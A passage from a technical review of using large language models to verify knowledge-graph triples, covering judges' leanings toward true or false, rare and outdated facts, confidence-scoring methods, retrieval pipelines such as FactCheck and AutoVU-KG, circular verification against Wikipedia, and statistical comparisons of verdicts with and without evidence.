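Older models tended to err in the other direction, by accepting too much. In the KGValidator tests by Boylan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everything, much as Llama-2-70B did. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar results from research on deception, where early models judged 67–99% of statements honest.

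Some recent models are strongly biased towards labelling claims false. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) had seven models judge claims in posts. When the claims were redacted, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 68–70% of the true ones false. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.62 and 0.63, which implies that they caught over 90% of the false claims. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.79. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better on complete triples, because redaction may have made true claims harder to recognise. Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran with thinking disabled, which may have lowered its score.

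One likely reason for the difference is how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. When *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) let Llama 3.1 answer "Not Enough Evidence", the model chose that answer for nearly half of the claims it judged without outside sources. If a prompt allows only "true" and "false", the model has to choose one of them for all such claims.

Models differ greatly in how often they answer "I don't know". *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 4,000 statements made from DBpedia triples, half of them false. The 7-billion-parameter model gave that answer to 554 statements, the 13-billion model to 104 and the 70-billion model to 3,536. The largest model was probably more cautious rather than less knowledgeable, and its score for correct answers was close to zero as a result.

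Much of this caution probably comes from post-training, when developers take a model that has learned from raw text and train it to follow instructions and prefer some kinds of answer over others. Training a model not to assert things it is unsure of could easily also make it more reluctant to confirm them. *From Leniency to Suspicion* examines how one open post-training recipe changes whose claims LLM fact-checkers accept.

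The form of the question also affects a model's answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reworded two-option questions about legal texts as yes-or-no questions. For example, a neutral question might ask whether a sentence is a definition or not, while the yes-or-no version asks "Is this sentence a definition?" In English, all five models chose the negative option 31% to 203% more often with the yes-or-no wording. GPT-4o's negative answers rose from 1,265 to 2,145, out of 3,394.

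Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means, but the figures better fit a shift towards rejecting the statement in both kinds of question. Braun's evidence is that "no" also seemed common when the question was "Do you disagree that this sentence is a definition?", where "no" means that the sentence is one. However, GPT-4o chose the positive option 2,129 times under the neutral wording, so if it were consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question equally often. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell short. If this shift carries over from legal texts to triples, asking "Is this triple true?" would itself produce some of the false rejections. Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish.

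The studies used different prompts and data, so model age is too simple an explanation for why older models lean towards "true" and newer ones towards "false". KGValidator's prompt, for example, tells the model to accept a range of correct answers, which encourages leniency. But prompts can't explain the whole difference, because with the same prompt on DBpedia, the formula gives Llama 3.1 a 70% chance of guessing "true" and DeepSeek-V3 a 27% chance.

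### Rare and recent facts

Popularity has a large effect on what a model can recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |

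The model had stored nearly all the rare facts but had trouble recalling them. Thinking raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and a much smaller share of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. It makes sense for a judge to use the extra computation on triples about obscure entities.

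Many entities in a large graph have no Wikipedia page, and the gap in stored knowledge is probably wider for them than for entities with the least-viewed pages. The gap was also much wider for small models, which most studies of triples have used.

Results by subject are rougher. On DBpedia, Shami and colleagues found fewer errors on common knowledge, and fewer on education and news than on architecture and transport. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* reports high scores for relations involving music groups and creative works and low ones for areas and mountains. But these scores also rise when a model answers instead of saying "I don't know", so they reflect both knowledge and willingness to answer.

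A judge cannot recognise facts newer than its training data, so k in the formula drops to zero and the share of new true triples it accepts is g. At DeepSeek-V3's value of g on DBpedia, that share would be about a quarter. A lenient judge would accept most of the new facts and most of the new errors.

A model's own knowledge is less reliable when a new fact has replaced an old one. A model whose training data ended before Roku moved would probably reject (Roku, headquarters, San Jose) with confidence, and more thinking would not fix the error. Calderon and colleagues left out facts that change over time, so their high figures don't apply here. This kind of judge is therefore poorly suited to a graph's newest entries, which editors have had the least time to check.

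### Using more than the verdict

A verdict of "true" doesn't show whether the judge was certain or nearly answered "false". *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods for scoring how likely a claim is to be true, most of which don't ask the model for a verdict. The methods were tested on three small models (Llama 3.1, Ministral and Phi-4-mini) and nine datasets, which together contain 52,668 claims written as sentences.

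Their main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a better score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC suits this comparison because it depends only on the ranking, so a method that gives every claim a low score isn't penalised for doing so. For a judge that answers only "true" or "false", it equals balanced accuracy.

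| Method | What it uses | Average ROC-AUC | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | probability of the claim's wording | 0.688 | 0.03 s |
| Perplexity | the same, averaged over the words | 0.675 | 0.03 s |
| Spoken verdict | a short explanation, then "TRUE" or "FALSE" | 0.720 | 0.25 s |
| SAPLMA | activations from one layer | 0.680 | 0.03 s |
| Sheeps | activations, weighted by word | 0.720 | 0.07 s |
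| INTRA | the same, combined over the middle layers | 0.733 | 0.06 s |
| GPT-4.1, spoken verdict | as above, with a much larger model | 0.840 | – |

#### Probabilities

An LLM assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, in a text. The sequence probability of a claim is the product of these probabilities. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" should get a higher value than the same sentence with "Vienna". But a true sentence with a rare name or an odd phrase also gets a low value. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that both sequence probability and perplexity failed on the rarest entities, and that sequence probability worked better for more popular ones.

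Reading the probability of the answer "true", as *Inside-Out* does with its two letters, avoids this problem because the claim's wording no longer directly affects the score. It also lets a user correct for a judge's leaning toward one answer. If a judge that leans toward "false" gives most true triples a probability of around 0.4, the user can lower the threshold for accepting a triple from 0.5 to 0.3. Finding the right threshold requires some human-labeled triples, and a threshold that works for birthplaces may not work for company headquarters.

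#### Repeated sampling

LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different verdicts. The share of "true" answers over several attempts gives a rough measure of confidence, and it works even with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. Taking the majority of three verdicts, as in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*, makes the result more stable but doesn't correct a leaning. If p is the chance that the judge accepts a triple on one attempt, the chance that at least two of three attempts accept it is

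p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For a true triple with p = 0.4, this comes to 0.35, so the vote makes a wrong rejection slightly more likely.

Vazhentsev and colleagues left sampling methods out of their comparison. These methods usually regenerate a text from its original prompt and check whether the new versions agree with it, but a claim from an unknown source has no such prompt. Asking the model for its verdict several times doesn't require the original prompt, though each attempt takes as much computation as the first.

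#### Activations

As an LLM processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. A classifier can learn which patterns go with true sentences and which with false ones. INTRA, the method that Vazhentsev and colleagues propose, has four steps:

1. The LLM reads the claim once, without writing anything.
2. At each layer, INTRA combines the activations for all the pieces of text into a weighted average. It learns the weights in training, so that informative words count for more.
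3. A simple classifier turns each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true.
4. INTRA puts these probabilities on a common scale and adds them up.

The final score is

score = b + Σ βₗ × q(pₗ)

where pₗ is the probability from layer l, q puts it on the common scale, and b and the weights βₗ come from training. The sum covers only the middle third of the layers, for instance layers 11 to 22 in Llama 3.1, because the first and last layers did much worse in tests.

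INTRA has the best average of the methods that run on small models, but its lead over the spoken verdict is fragile. It was trained on part of PopQA, a set of claims about entities of varying popularity, and another part of PopQA is one of the nine test sets. With Llama 3.1, leaving out PopQA cuts its lead from 3.0 points to 1.3. With Ministral, the spoken verdict scores higher, at 0.730 to 0.711. INTRA's clearest advantage is speed, since it takes about a quarter of the time the spoken verdict does. That could justify using it on a large graph with human labels from the same domain.

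Using a bigger model helped more than any of these techniques. GPT-4.1's plain verdict scored 0.84 on average, which seems inconsistent with GPT-4o's poor results on DBpedia. The claims were probably easier to interpret, since Vazhentsev and colleagues had filtered out about a fifth of them, mostly because they were too vague to check. Many were also artificial. GPT-4.1 scored 0.995 on template sentences stating which country a city is in, but 0.767 on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims checked by people, and 0.628 on X-Fact, which covers 25 languages. Outsiders can't access the activations of closed models such as GPT-4.1, so the activation methods can't be combined with them.

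What a classifier learns depends on its training labels. INTRA learns to predict whether a claim is true. The classifier in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* learns from an LLM's own answers to estimate how the LLM would do on all 16.9 million DBpedia triples without generating every answer. It would reproduce the LLM's mistakes, so it is suitable for evaluating the LLM but not for cleaning up DBpedia.

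Most of these classifiers also have only two classes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they must therefore label a statement true or false even when it concerns an entity absent from the LLM's training data, and argues for a third class, "neither". Without that class, a score near 0.5 could mean that the LLM has conflicting information about the triple or none.

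## Finding documents for the judge

A model that can't judge a fact from its training alone can still judge it correctly when given a page that states it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt along with the triple. The verdict depends heavily on the text the search finds, and the search takes nearly all of the time.

### One triple through the pipeline

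Shami and colleagues built a RAG pipeline for FactCheck and collected pages for 13,530 triples. Here is an example of how the pipeline would handle (Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw). The sentences and questions in the example are invented.

A small model, Gemma 2, first rewrites the triple as a sentence, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Searching for the raw notation tends to lead back to the page the triple came from, while searching for an ordinary sentence finds a wider range of pages. If the sentence changes the triple's meaning, the evidence gathered in every later step will be about the wrong claim.

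As a safeguard, the same model writes up to ten questions, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "Was Marie Curie born in Warsaw?", because different wordings may retrieve pages that the sentence misses. Another model scores each question from 0 to 1 by how close it is to the sentence, and the pipeline keeps the best three that score at least 0.5. This partly undermines the safeguard, because the questions closest to a distorted sentence are likely to repeat the distortion. It could also make false triples harder to detect. If a triple gave Vienna as Curie's birthplace, "Was Marie Curie born in Vienna?" would probably outrank "Where was Marie Curie born?", which is more likely to retrieve pages that mention Warsaw.

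The pipeline then searches Google for the sentence and each of the three questions, requesting up to 100 results per search. It sets the language to English and the location to the United States, which keeps results comparable but may miss the best page on some topics, such as a Polish village. Triples had 155 pages on average, though some had none and one had 337. The software could not extract any text from about 13% of the pages.

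Next, the pipeline drops pages from the graph's own source, which for DBpedia is Wikipedia. A ranking model compares the remaining pages with the sentence and keeps ten. The pipeline cuts these into short passages so that the judge doesn't have to read whole pages, and overlaps the passages so that a fact is less likely to be split between two. But a page can resemble the sentence without supporting it, and a passage that says "she was born there in 1867" doesn't show where she was born if only an earlier passage names the city.

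Shami and colleagues had the models explain their mistakes and grouped the explanations by topic. On DBpedia, 11–13% of the mistakes fell into a group where the passages lacked the claimed details or didn't mention the entities. This gives a rough idea of how often the search caused the mistake, though a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what went wrong.

### Six minutes per triple

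Collecting the pages took about 364 seconds per triple. Writing the questions took just under 10 seconds, getting the lists of results took under 4, and downloading the pages took 350. Judging then took only 1.6 to 2.9 seconds.

A person needs 70 seconds to check a triple about a new entity, according to the cost function of Gao and colleagues, so the software took five times as long. It can run unattended and handle many triples at once, but checking a million triples one after another would take more than 11 years.

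Much of this time seems avoidable, because the pipeline downloads about 155 pages and keeps only ten. Ranking Google's short previews first and downloading only the best ten pages might cut the time from 350 seconds to about 23, but it could miss pages whose previews don't show the fact. Shami and colleagues had a good reason to download so many pages, since they published the collection so that other researchers could test their own search methods.

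### Checking a fact against its own source

DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia. If Wikipedia wrongly gave Curie's birthplace as Vienna, DBpedia would repeat the error, and a judge that read the Wikipedia article would confirm it. This is circular verification, which can reveal that a program copied a fact incorrectly but not that the article itself is wrong.

Removing Wikipedia's own pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because other sites copy them. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) suggests that Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, may largely reword Wikipedia. A filter that checks only for Wikipedia's web address would let Grokipedia's pages through.

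The filter also removes good evidence. This hardly matters for Marie Curie, whose birthplace is on many other pages. But for a minor railway station or a species of beetle, the Wikipedia article may be the only page in English that states the fact, and without it a true triple reaches the judge with no support. Shami and colleagues don't report how their judges did with Wikipedia left in, so it is unknown how much this loss matters.

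LLMpedia gives a rough sense of how much harder it is to check claims without Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and split a sample of them into single claims. Where the subject had a Wikipedia article, that article supported 68.4% of the claims. For subjects without one, the researchers searched 133 vetted websites, blocking Wikipedia and its copies, and found support for 57.6%, counting only subjects for which the search found usable pages. The model may also know less about subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover, so missing evidence may not explain the whole gap.

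A pipeline could avoid some of the loss by setting the excluded pages aside and reporting separately which triples only they support.

### Other places to look

KGValidator can also use a user's own documents as evidence. This suits a company's internal graph, since the public web has little information about most of its facts. But if a program built the graph from the same documents, the check is circular again. For example, the errors in the Korean enterprise graph of Heo and colleagues came from both faulty extraction and mistakes in the source documents, and rereading the documents could reveal only the extraction errors.

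A second knowledge graph is quick to search and easy to interpret, but it has gaps. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) tests a system on 1,000 true and false sentences from the FEVER dataset. The system looks up the entities in DBpedia, gives the five most relevant triples to a model, and searches the web only if the triples aren't enough to judge the sentence.

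| Evidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| DBpedia, then web if needed | 0.920 | 0.916 |

GPT-4o mini judged the evidence in all three rows. The combination is barely more accurate than the web alone. Its main advantage is that it needs fewer searches. One version of the system used the web for only about 23% of the claims.

Two graphs may also draw on the same source, as DBpedia and Wikidata do with Wikipedia. The problem is most obvious when the evidence comes from the graph under test. In *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026) let their judge look up Wikidata while it judged Wikidata triples. They therefore removed the triple being judged from the results, along with its reverse and any versions under other names. The neighbouring triples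 were still useful, as accuracy fell from 93.6% to 83.7% without the graph. Without Wikipedia and web search, it fell to 80.5%.

Wikidata statements can also have references, which are links to their sources. The judge can read the linked page without a search and check whether it supports the statement. However, the statements that most need checking often have no reference.

### Finding sources for Wikidata statements

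In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) looked for sources for Wikidata statements that lacked a reference the site's rules require. They found 53 such statements about Václav Havel, the former Czech president.

For each statement, their software searches Google for the subject, predicate and object, excludes Wikipedia, and takes the top five results. An LLM reads one paragraph at a time and decides whether it directly proves the statement, contains some indications, or doesn't allow the statement to be inferred. Only direct proof counts as support. The researchers prompt the model to use only the given text, and they keep the supporting paragraph so that a person can check it.

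They demonstrated this on the claim that Havel received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. Two of the five results were PDFs, which the software couldn't read, but two of the other three pages confirmed the claim. The whole process took about 15 seconds.

Another example shows how circular verification can get past a filter. Llama 3 wrongly rejected the claim that Havel won the Concordia Prize when it relied on its own knowledge, but accepted it after reading a list of his awards on an astrology website. The list includes entries such as "participant in the resistance and resistance against communism", which reads like a database label. The site may well have copied the list from Wikidata, in which case the model checked an unsourced statement against a copy of the same statement.

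Adam and Kliegr also tried following the references in the subject's Wikipedia article. These sources are usually more reliable and less likely to be about a different entity with the same name, but there are fewer of them, and checking five statements about bioluminescence took almost 25 minutes. In one case, GPT-4 accepted the true statement that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence, based on a paragraph that doesn't support it. According to GPT-4's own output, the paragraph didn't mention phosphorescence.

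The study's only large test involved no searching. Adam and Kliegr gave Llama 3 the abstracts of biomedical papers, along with 1,719 true statements about correlations and the same number of false ones, which they made by swapping the object. When the model found support, it was right 88% of the time, but it found support for only 44% of the true statements. It sometimes treated a slightly reworded name as a different entity.

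The researchers consider 44% satisfactory because a statement needs only one supporting document and a web search usually finds several. This is reasonable, but each extra document also gives the model another chance to accept a false statement. The model accepted about 6% of the false statements. If it read three independent documents with the same error rates and accepted any statement that at least one of them supported, it would accept about 83% of the true statements and 18% of the false ones.

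### Finding outdated facts

An outdated triple, such as one that gives Roku's old headquarters, needs a different search because many pages still support it. *AutoVU-KG* (Gader and Algergawy, 2025) searches for the current value instead of evidence for the stored one.

An LLM first sorts predicates into those that can change, such as a company's chief executive, and those that normally can't, such as a birthplace. In a graph about people, this left 47.8% of the facts to check. The system turns the predicate into a question like "Who is the current CEO of Roku?" and searches the web. Since the question leaves out the stored name, the search isn't biased towards pages that repeat it. The model reads up to ten passages with their titles and dates, names the current holder, and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If its confidence is high and its answer differs from the name in the graph,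 the system replaces the graph's name. Less confident answers go to a person.

Gader and Algergawy tested three models on entries from Wikidata, with one person checking the answers:

| | Company CEOs (339) | Leaders of international organisations (325) |
|---|---|---|
| Entries out of date | 46% | 62% |
| Correct answers without search | 44–48% | 19–27% |
| Correct answers with search | 87–93% | 70–73% |
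| Outdated entries corrected | 82–90% | 59–65% |

Search clearly helped, but the system would also introduce errors. GPT-4o mini had the best results on international organisations, but by the figures in the table's source, it still gave the wrong name for roughly 16 of the 125 or so entries that were already correct. It rated 91% of its wrong answers about these organisations as high confidence, so most would have gone into the graph without review. Llama 3.1 rated only 27% of its wrong answers as high confidence. Gader and Algergawy suggest that Llama 3.1 gave lower confidence ratings because it used about ten passages, which sometimes disagreed, while GPT-4o mini relied on one or a few sources.

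Some failures came from ambiguous names. A search for the head of Ada Motors, listed as "Ada", also returned pages about the American Diabetes Association. Adding the entity's description to the query might help, as it does in the judge's prompt.

### One fixed query or several attempts

FactCheck, AutoVU-KG and Adam and Kliegr's software all choose their queries before searching and don't revise them based on the results. Heo and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. A query that is too broad finds pages that mention the entity but not the fact, and one that is too specific finds nothing if the documents word the fact differently.

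The AgentKGV system lets the model choose whether to search and what to search for. If it searches, it can try "Hamlet", "Hamlet written by" or "Hamlet author Shakespeare", read the top five documents, and write a new query based on what it found, for up to eight turns. The researchers compared this with a single search and with IRCoT, an older method that alternates between reasoning and searching, using the same small model for all three.

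| Method | English: mean of F1(T) and F1(F) | English: searches per triple | Korean: sensitivity | Korean: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.656 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| One search | 0.777 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| IRCoT | 0.834 | 5.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| AgentKGV, untrained | 0.832 | 1.82 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| AgentKGV, trained | 0.871 | 1.63 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

(The English results are for rare predicates. The Korean columns are calculated from the F1 scores.)

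On the English triples, which had artificial errors, even one search helped a lot, and the untrained agent matched IRCoT with a third as many searches. The Korean triples, which had natural errors, were much harder. A single search mostly led the judge to label more triples "false". Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.04 with one search and 0.07 with none, so the search brought no real gain. IRCoT reached 0.13, the untrained agent 0.12, and the trained agent 0.22. Searching repeatedly helped, but even the trained agent accepted more than half of the errors.

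The training had two stages. The small model first learned from successful searches by a much larger one, which raised its accuracy on the English triples but also raised the number of searches to 3.24. It then practised on whole triples and received a reward of

reward = correctness − α × (number of searches − 1)

if it searched at least once. Correctness is 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 for an unreadable one. With α at 0.05, as in the English test, another search pays off only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than five percentage points. This halved the number of searches without lowering accuracy.

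Ma and colleagues compared an agent with a single-pass judge that had access to the same sources. The agent was more accurate with all three models they tried, on both Freebase and Wikidata triples. It also used more computation, so better queries may not fully explain its higher accuracy. The agent cost about one cent per Freebase triple and 0.6 cents per Wikidata triple, close to what Ojha and Talukdar paid crowd workers.

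### When the search finds nothing

A search can refute some triples directly. A page that gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw rules out Vienna, because a person has only one birthplace. But few pages list the prizes that Havel didn't win, so a search for a false award will usually find nothing.

How much this says about the triple depends on how likely the search was to find support if the triple were true. Let s be the share of true triples for which the search finds support, and f the share of false triples for which it does. If it finds none, then

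P(true) = μ(1 − s) / (μ(1 − s) + (1 − μ)(1 − f))

Suppose μ is 0.85, as in DBpedia, and f is 0.05. For famous entities, s might be 0.9, and finding nothing would lower the probability that the triple is true from 85% to 37%. For obscure entities, s might be 0.2, and finding nothing would lower the probability only to 83%. Reading only a few pages also keeps s low. *Beyond Questions* found that 20 web documents held only 41% of the information in 200.

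Many pipelines treat an empty search as a reason to answer "false". Shami and colleagues list "retrieval failure" alongside contradiction as a way such systems handle false triples. Heo and colleagues score a triple as false if the judge searches but never gives a valid answer. Adam and Kliegr count both "some indications" and "cannot be inferred" as negative. This is harmless for finding references but would work poorly for finding errors. With the error rates from Adam and Kliegr's biomedical test and a μ of 0.85, fewer than a quarter of the rejected triples would be false.

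Ma and colleagues' agent must give a verdict when it reaches its limit of ten turns. It used 9.8 turns on average for Freebase triples, so it probably often reached the limit. On one set of 1,000 Freebase triples, it made 128 errors, 37 of them because evidence was missing. In a manual check of 100 correct verdicts, the evidence was sufficient for 85. Ma and colleagues recommend that, outside benchmarks, the agent abstain and leave the decision to a person when evidence is missing or contradictory.

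LLMpedia uses a separate label for claims with missing evidence. Wikipedia contradicted only 1.2% of GPT-5 mini's claims and lacked the evidence to settle another 30.5%. A judge that counted all unsupported claims as false would have reported an error rate of nearly 32%.

A better search can also change an open verdict. Kolli and colleagues took 150 FEVER claims labelled "not enough information" for which their system had found evidence. For more than 70% of them, at least one of two human annotators considered the evidence sufficient. The sample contains only claims with some evidence, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But it suggests that a pipeline should keep its open triples and search for evidence on them again later.

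## The same triples judged with and without evidence

Searching for evidence takes much longer than judging a triple, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the verdicts considerably. To measure the improvement, researchers can have one model judge the same triples twice, first from its parametric knowledge and then with retrieved context in the prompt. Boylan and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 with models that are now old, and Shami and colleagues ran a much larger one for FactCheck.

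### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with different sources

Boylan and colleagues kept KGValidator's prompt fixed and changed only the source of the context. The table gives the share of correct verdicts. About half of the triples in each set are true, so guessing would score about 0.50.

| Test set | Model | No context | Wikidata | Wikidata and Wikipedia | Web | Wikidata and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
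| CoDEx-S | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CoDEx-S | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| FB15K-237N | GPT-3.5 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| FB15K-237N | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Wiki27K | GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Wiki27K | GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| WN18RR | GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| WN18RR | GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
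| UMLS | GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| UMLS | GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The largest gain was GPT-3.5's on CoDEx, from 0.54 to 0.91. Without context, the model accepted 97% of the true triples but rejected only about 11% of the false ones. With Wikidata and web context, it rejected about 85% of the false triples and still accepted 97% of the true ones.

However, CoDEx comes from Wikidata, so the Wikidata entry may well contain the triple being tested. Boylan and colleagues describe removing links to outside databases from the entry, but not removing the triple. The web-only score of 0.77 is probably a better guide to how much independent evidence adds, although a web search can also lead back to Wikidata.

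Wiki27K also comes from Wikidata, but giving GPT-3.5 the Wikidata entry raised its accuracy on this dataset only from 0.71 to 0.74. The model rejected many more false triples but also stopped accepting about a quarter of the true ones. KGValidator searches Wikidata for the subject's name and takes the top result, so some entries may have described a different entity with the same name. If the search finds nothing, the model falls back on its own knowledge, so some verdicts labelled "with context" were made without any.

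GPT-4 gained little from any source of evidence. On FB15K-237N, it already rejected about 89% of the false triples without evidence. It did worse on the true triples, accepting only 72%, and this fell to 59% when it was given evidence from Wikidata and Wikipedia.

No evidence source helped much on UMLS, where accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.64. Llama-2-70B didn't benefit either. With every source, it accepted essentially every triple in the three datasets it was tested on, and its accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.60.

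### How much 150 triples can show

Each score in the table rests on 150 triples. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n triples is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of p = 0.81 on n = 150 triples, the standard error is 0.032, so the true accuracy could easily be six points higher or lower. If the two runs had used different triples, two accuracies near 0.8 would have to differ by about nine points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

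Because both runs used the same triples, a more sensitive test can count only the verdicts that changed between right and wrong. GPT-4's rise from 0.81 to 0.83 on FB15K-237N is a net gain of three triples. In the most favourable case, the context corrected three verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. It takes six changes in the same direction to bring this probability below 5%, so with 150 triples no gain smaller than four points can be significant at the 5% level.

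GPT-3.5's gains are large enough with every source on CoDEx and FB15K-237N, with the web on WN18RR, and with Wikidata and Wikipedia on Wiki27K. The ten-point gains with the web on Wiki27K are borderline. GPT-4's largest gains are five points, on CoDEx and UMLS with Wikidata, and they would be large enough only if the context changed almost none of its correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

The study gives good evidence that context can substantially improve a weak judge. With context from Wikidata and the web, GPT-3.5 roughly matched GPT-4 on CoDEx and FB15K-237N. The samples are too small to show whether context helped GPT-4.

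### FactCheck's results

FactCheck has 13,530 triples, enough to reduce the sampling error in accuracy to about two points on FactBench and one on DBpedia. Shami and colleagues tested four small open models and one commercial model, GPT-4o mini. Each table cell gives F1(T), then F1(F). The first three methods use only the model's own knowledge.

| Test set | Model | Direct question | Template | Template and examples | Evidence |
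|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | Gemma2 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| FactBench | Qwen2.5 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.85 |
| FactBench | Llama 3.1 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| FactBench | Mistral | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| FactBench | GPT-4o mini | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
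| YAGO | Gemma2 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 |
| YAGO | Qwen2.5 | 0.42 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.03 |
| YAGO | Llama 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.02 | 0.52 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.02 |
| YAGO | Mistral | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| YAGO | GPT-4o mini | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.02 |
| DBpedia | Gemma2 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 0.37 | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.38 |
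| DBpedia | Qwen2.5 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.39 |
| DBpedia | Llama 3.1 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.33 |
| DBpedia | Mistral | 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 0.89 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.38 |
| DBpedia | GPT-4o mini | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.37 |

On FactBench, evidence raised both F1(T) and F1(F) for every model. GPT-4o mini's F1(T) rose from 0.52 to 0.91. The DBpedia results look mixed. Evidence raised Qwen2.5's F1(T) from 0.63 to 0.82 but lowered Gemma2's from 0.85 to 0.79, and F1(F) rose by a few points at most.

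### What changed in the verdicts

Sensitivity and specificity show whether a judge became better at telling true triples from false ones or only changed its leaning, and both follow from the F1 scores. Let a be the number of true triples the judge accepts, b the number of false triples it rejects, e the number of wrong verdicts and N the number of triples. Then

F1(T) = 2a / (2a + e)

F1(F) = 2b / (2b + e)

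a + b + e = N

Solving these for a and b and dividing by the numbers of true and false triples gives sensitivity and specificity. The method seems to work well despite the rounded scores. For Gemma2 with evidence on DBpedia, it gives about 2,930 wrong verdicts, compared with the 2,960 that Shami and colleagues counted.

These are the results for the direct question and for evidence, with sensitivity first and specificity second:

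| Model | FactBench, direct | FactBench, evidence | DBpedia, direct | DBpedia, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.63 / 0.61 |
| Mistral | 0.58 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.70 |

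On FactBench, evidence improved the judges' performance mostly by leading them to accept more true triples. Without evidence, GPT-4o mini rejected nearly every false triple but also about two thirds of the true ones. With evidence, four of the five models rejected fewer false triples, but this loss was much smaller than the gain on true triples.

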